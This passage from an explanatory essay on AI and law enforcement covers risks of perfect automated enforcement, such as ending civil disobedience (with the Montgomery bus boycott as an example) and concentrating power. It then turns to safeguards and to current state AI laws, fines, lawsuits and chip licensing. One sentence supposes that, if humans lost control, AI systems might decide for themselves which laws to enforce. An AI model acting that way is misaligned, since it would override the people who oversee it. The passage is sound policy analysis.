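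Better enforcement could be harmful. By Becker's condition, an authority that detected every offense could deter most of them with small fines. That would help against fraud, but Kolt worries that it would also end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to challenge. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses and soon organized a car pool. The city did not obtain a court order against the car pool until November 13, 1956, the same day the Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation. An enforcer that acted immediately could have stopped the car pool in its first week.

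Such an enforcer would give great power to whoever directed it. Kolt writes that developers could have their agents overlook violations that suit their business, and authoritarian governments could use agents to suppress dissent. If humans lost control, AI systems might decide for themselves which laws to enforce. Like Hoel, he is therefore wary of giving AI systems legal rights that they could use to shape the law, as companies have.

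Fairly ordinary precautions could guard against some of these dangers. A legislature could require human lawmakers to approve every rule in a form they can understand, and courts could use models from developers that have no stake in the case. Human judges could keep the final say over arrests, seizures of property and changes to the enforcement software. These safeguards would make government slower and more expensive, so they would be under constant pressure from the competition that O'Keefe and Kulveit and their colleagues describe.

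### What governments can do in December 2026

For now, human authorities hold considerable power over AI developers, although fines are a small part of it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation of its frontier-AI law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Lawsuits could cost developers more than fines. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable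 models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The federal government can also restrict access to hardware. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Refusing a license can prevent a data center from getting the chips at all, whereas a large developer can easily afford a $1 million fine. But the licenses work only if officials can find out where the chips go and are willing to refuse powerful customers.
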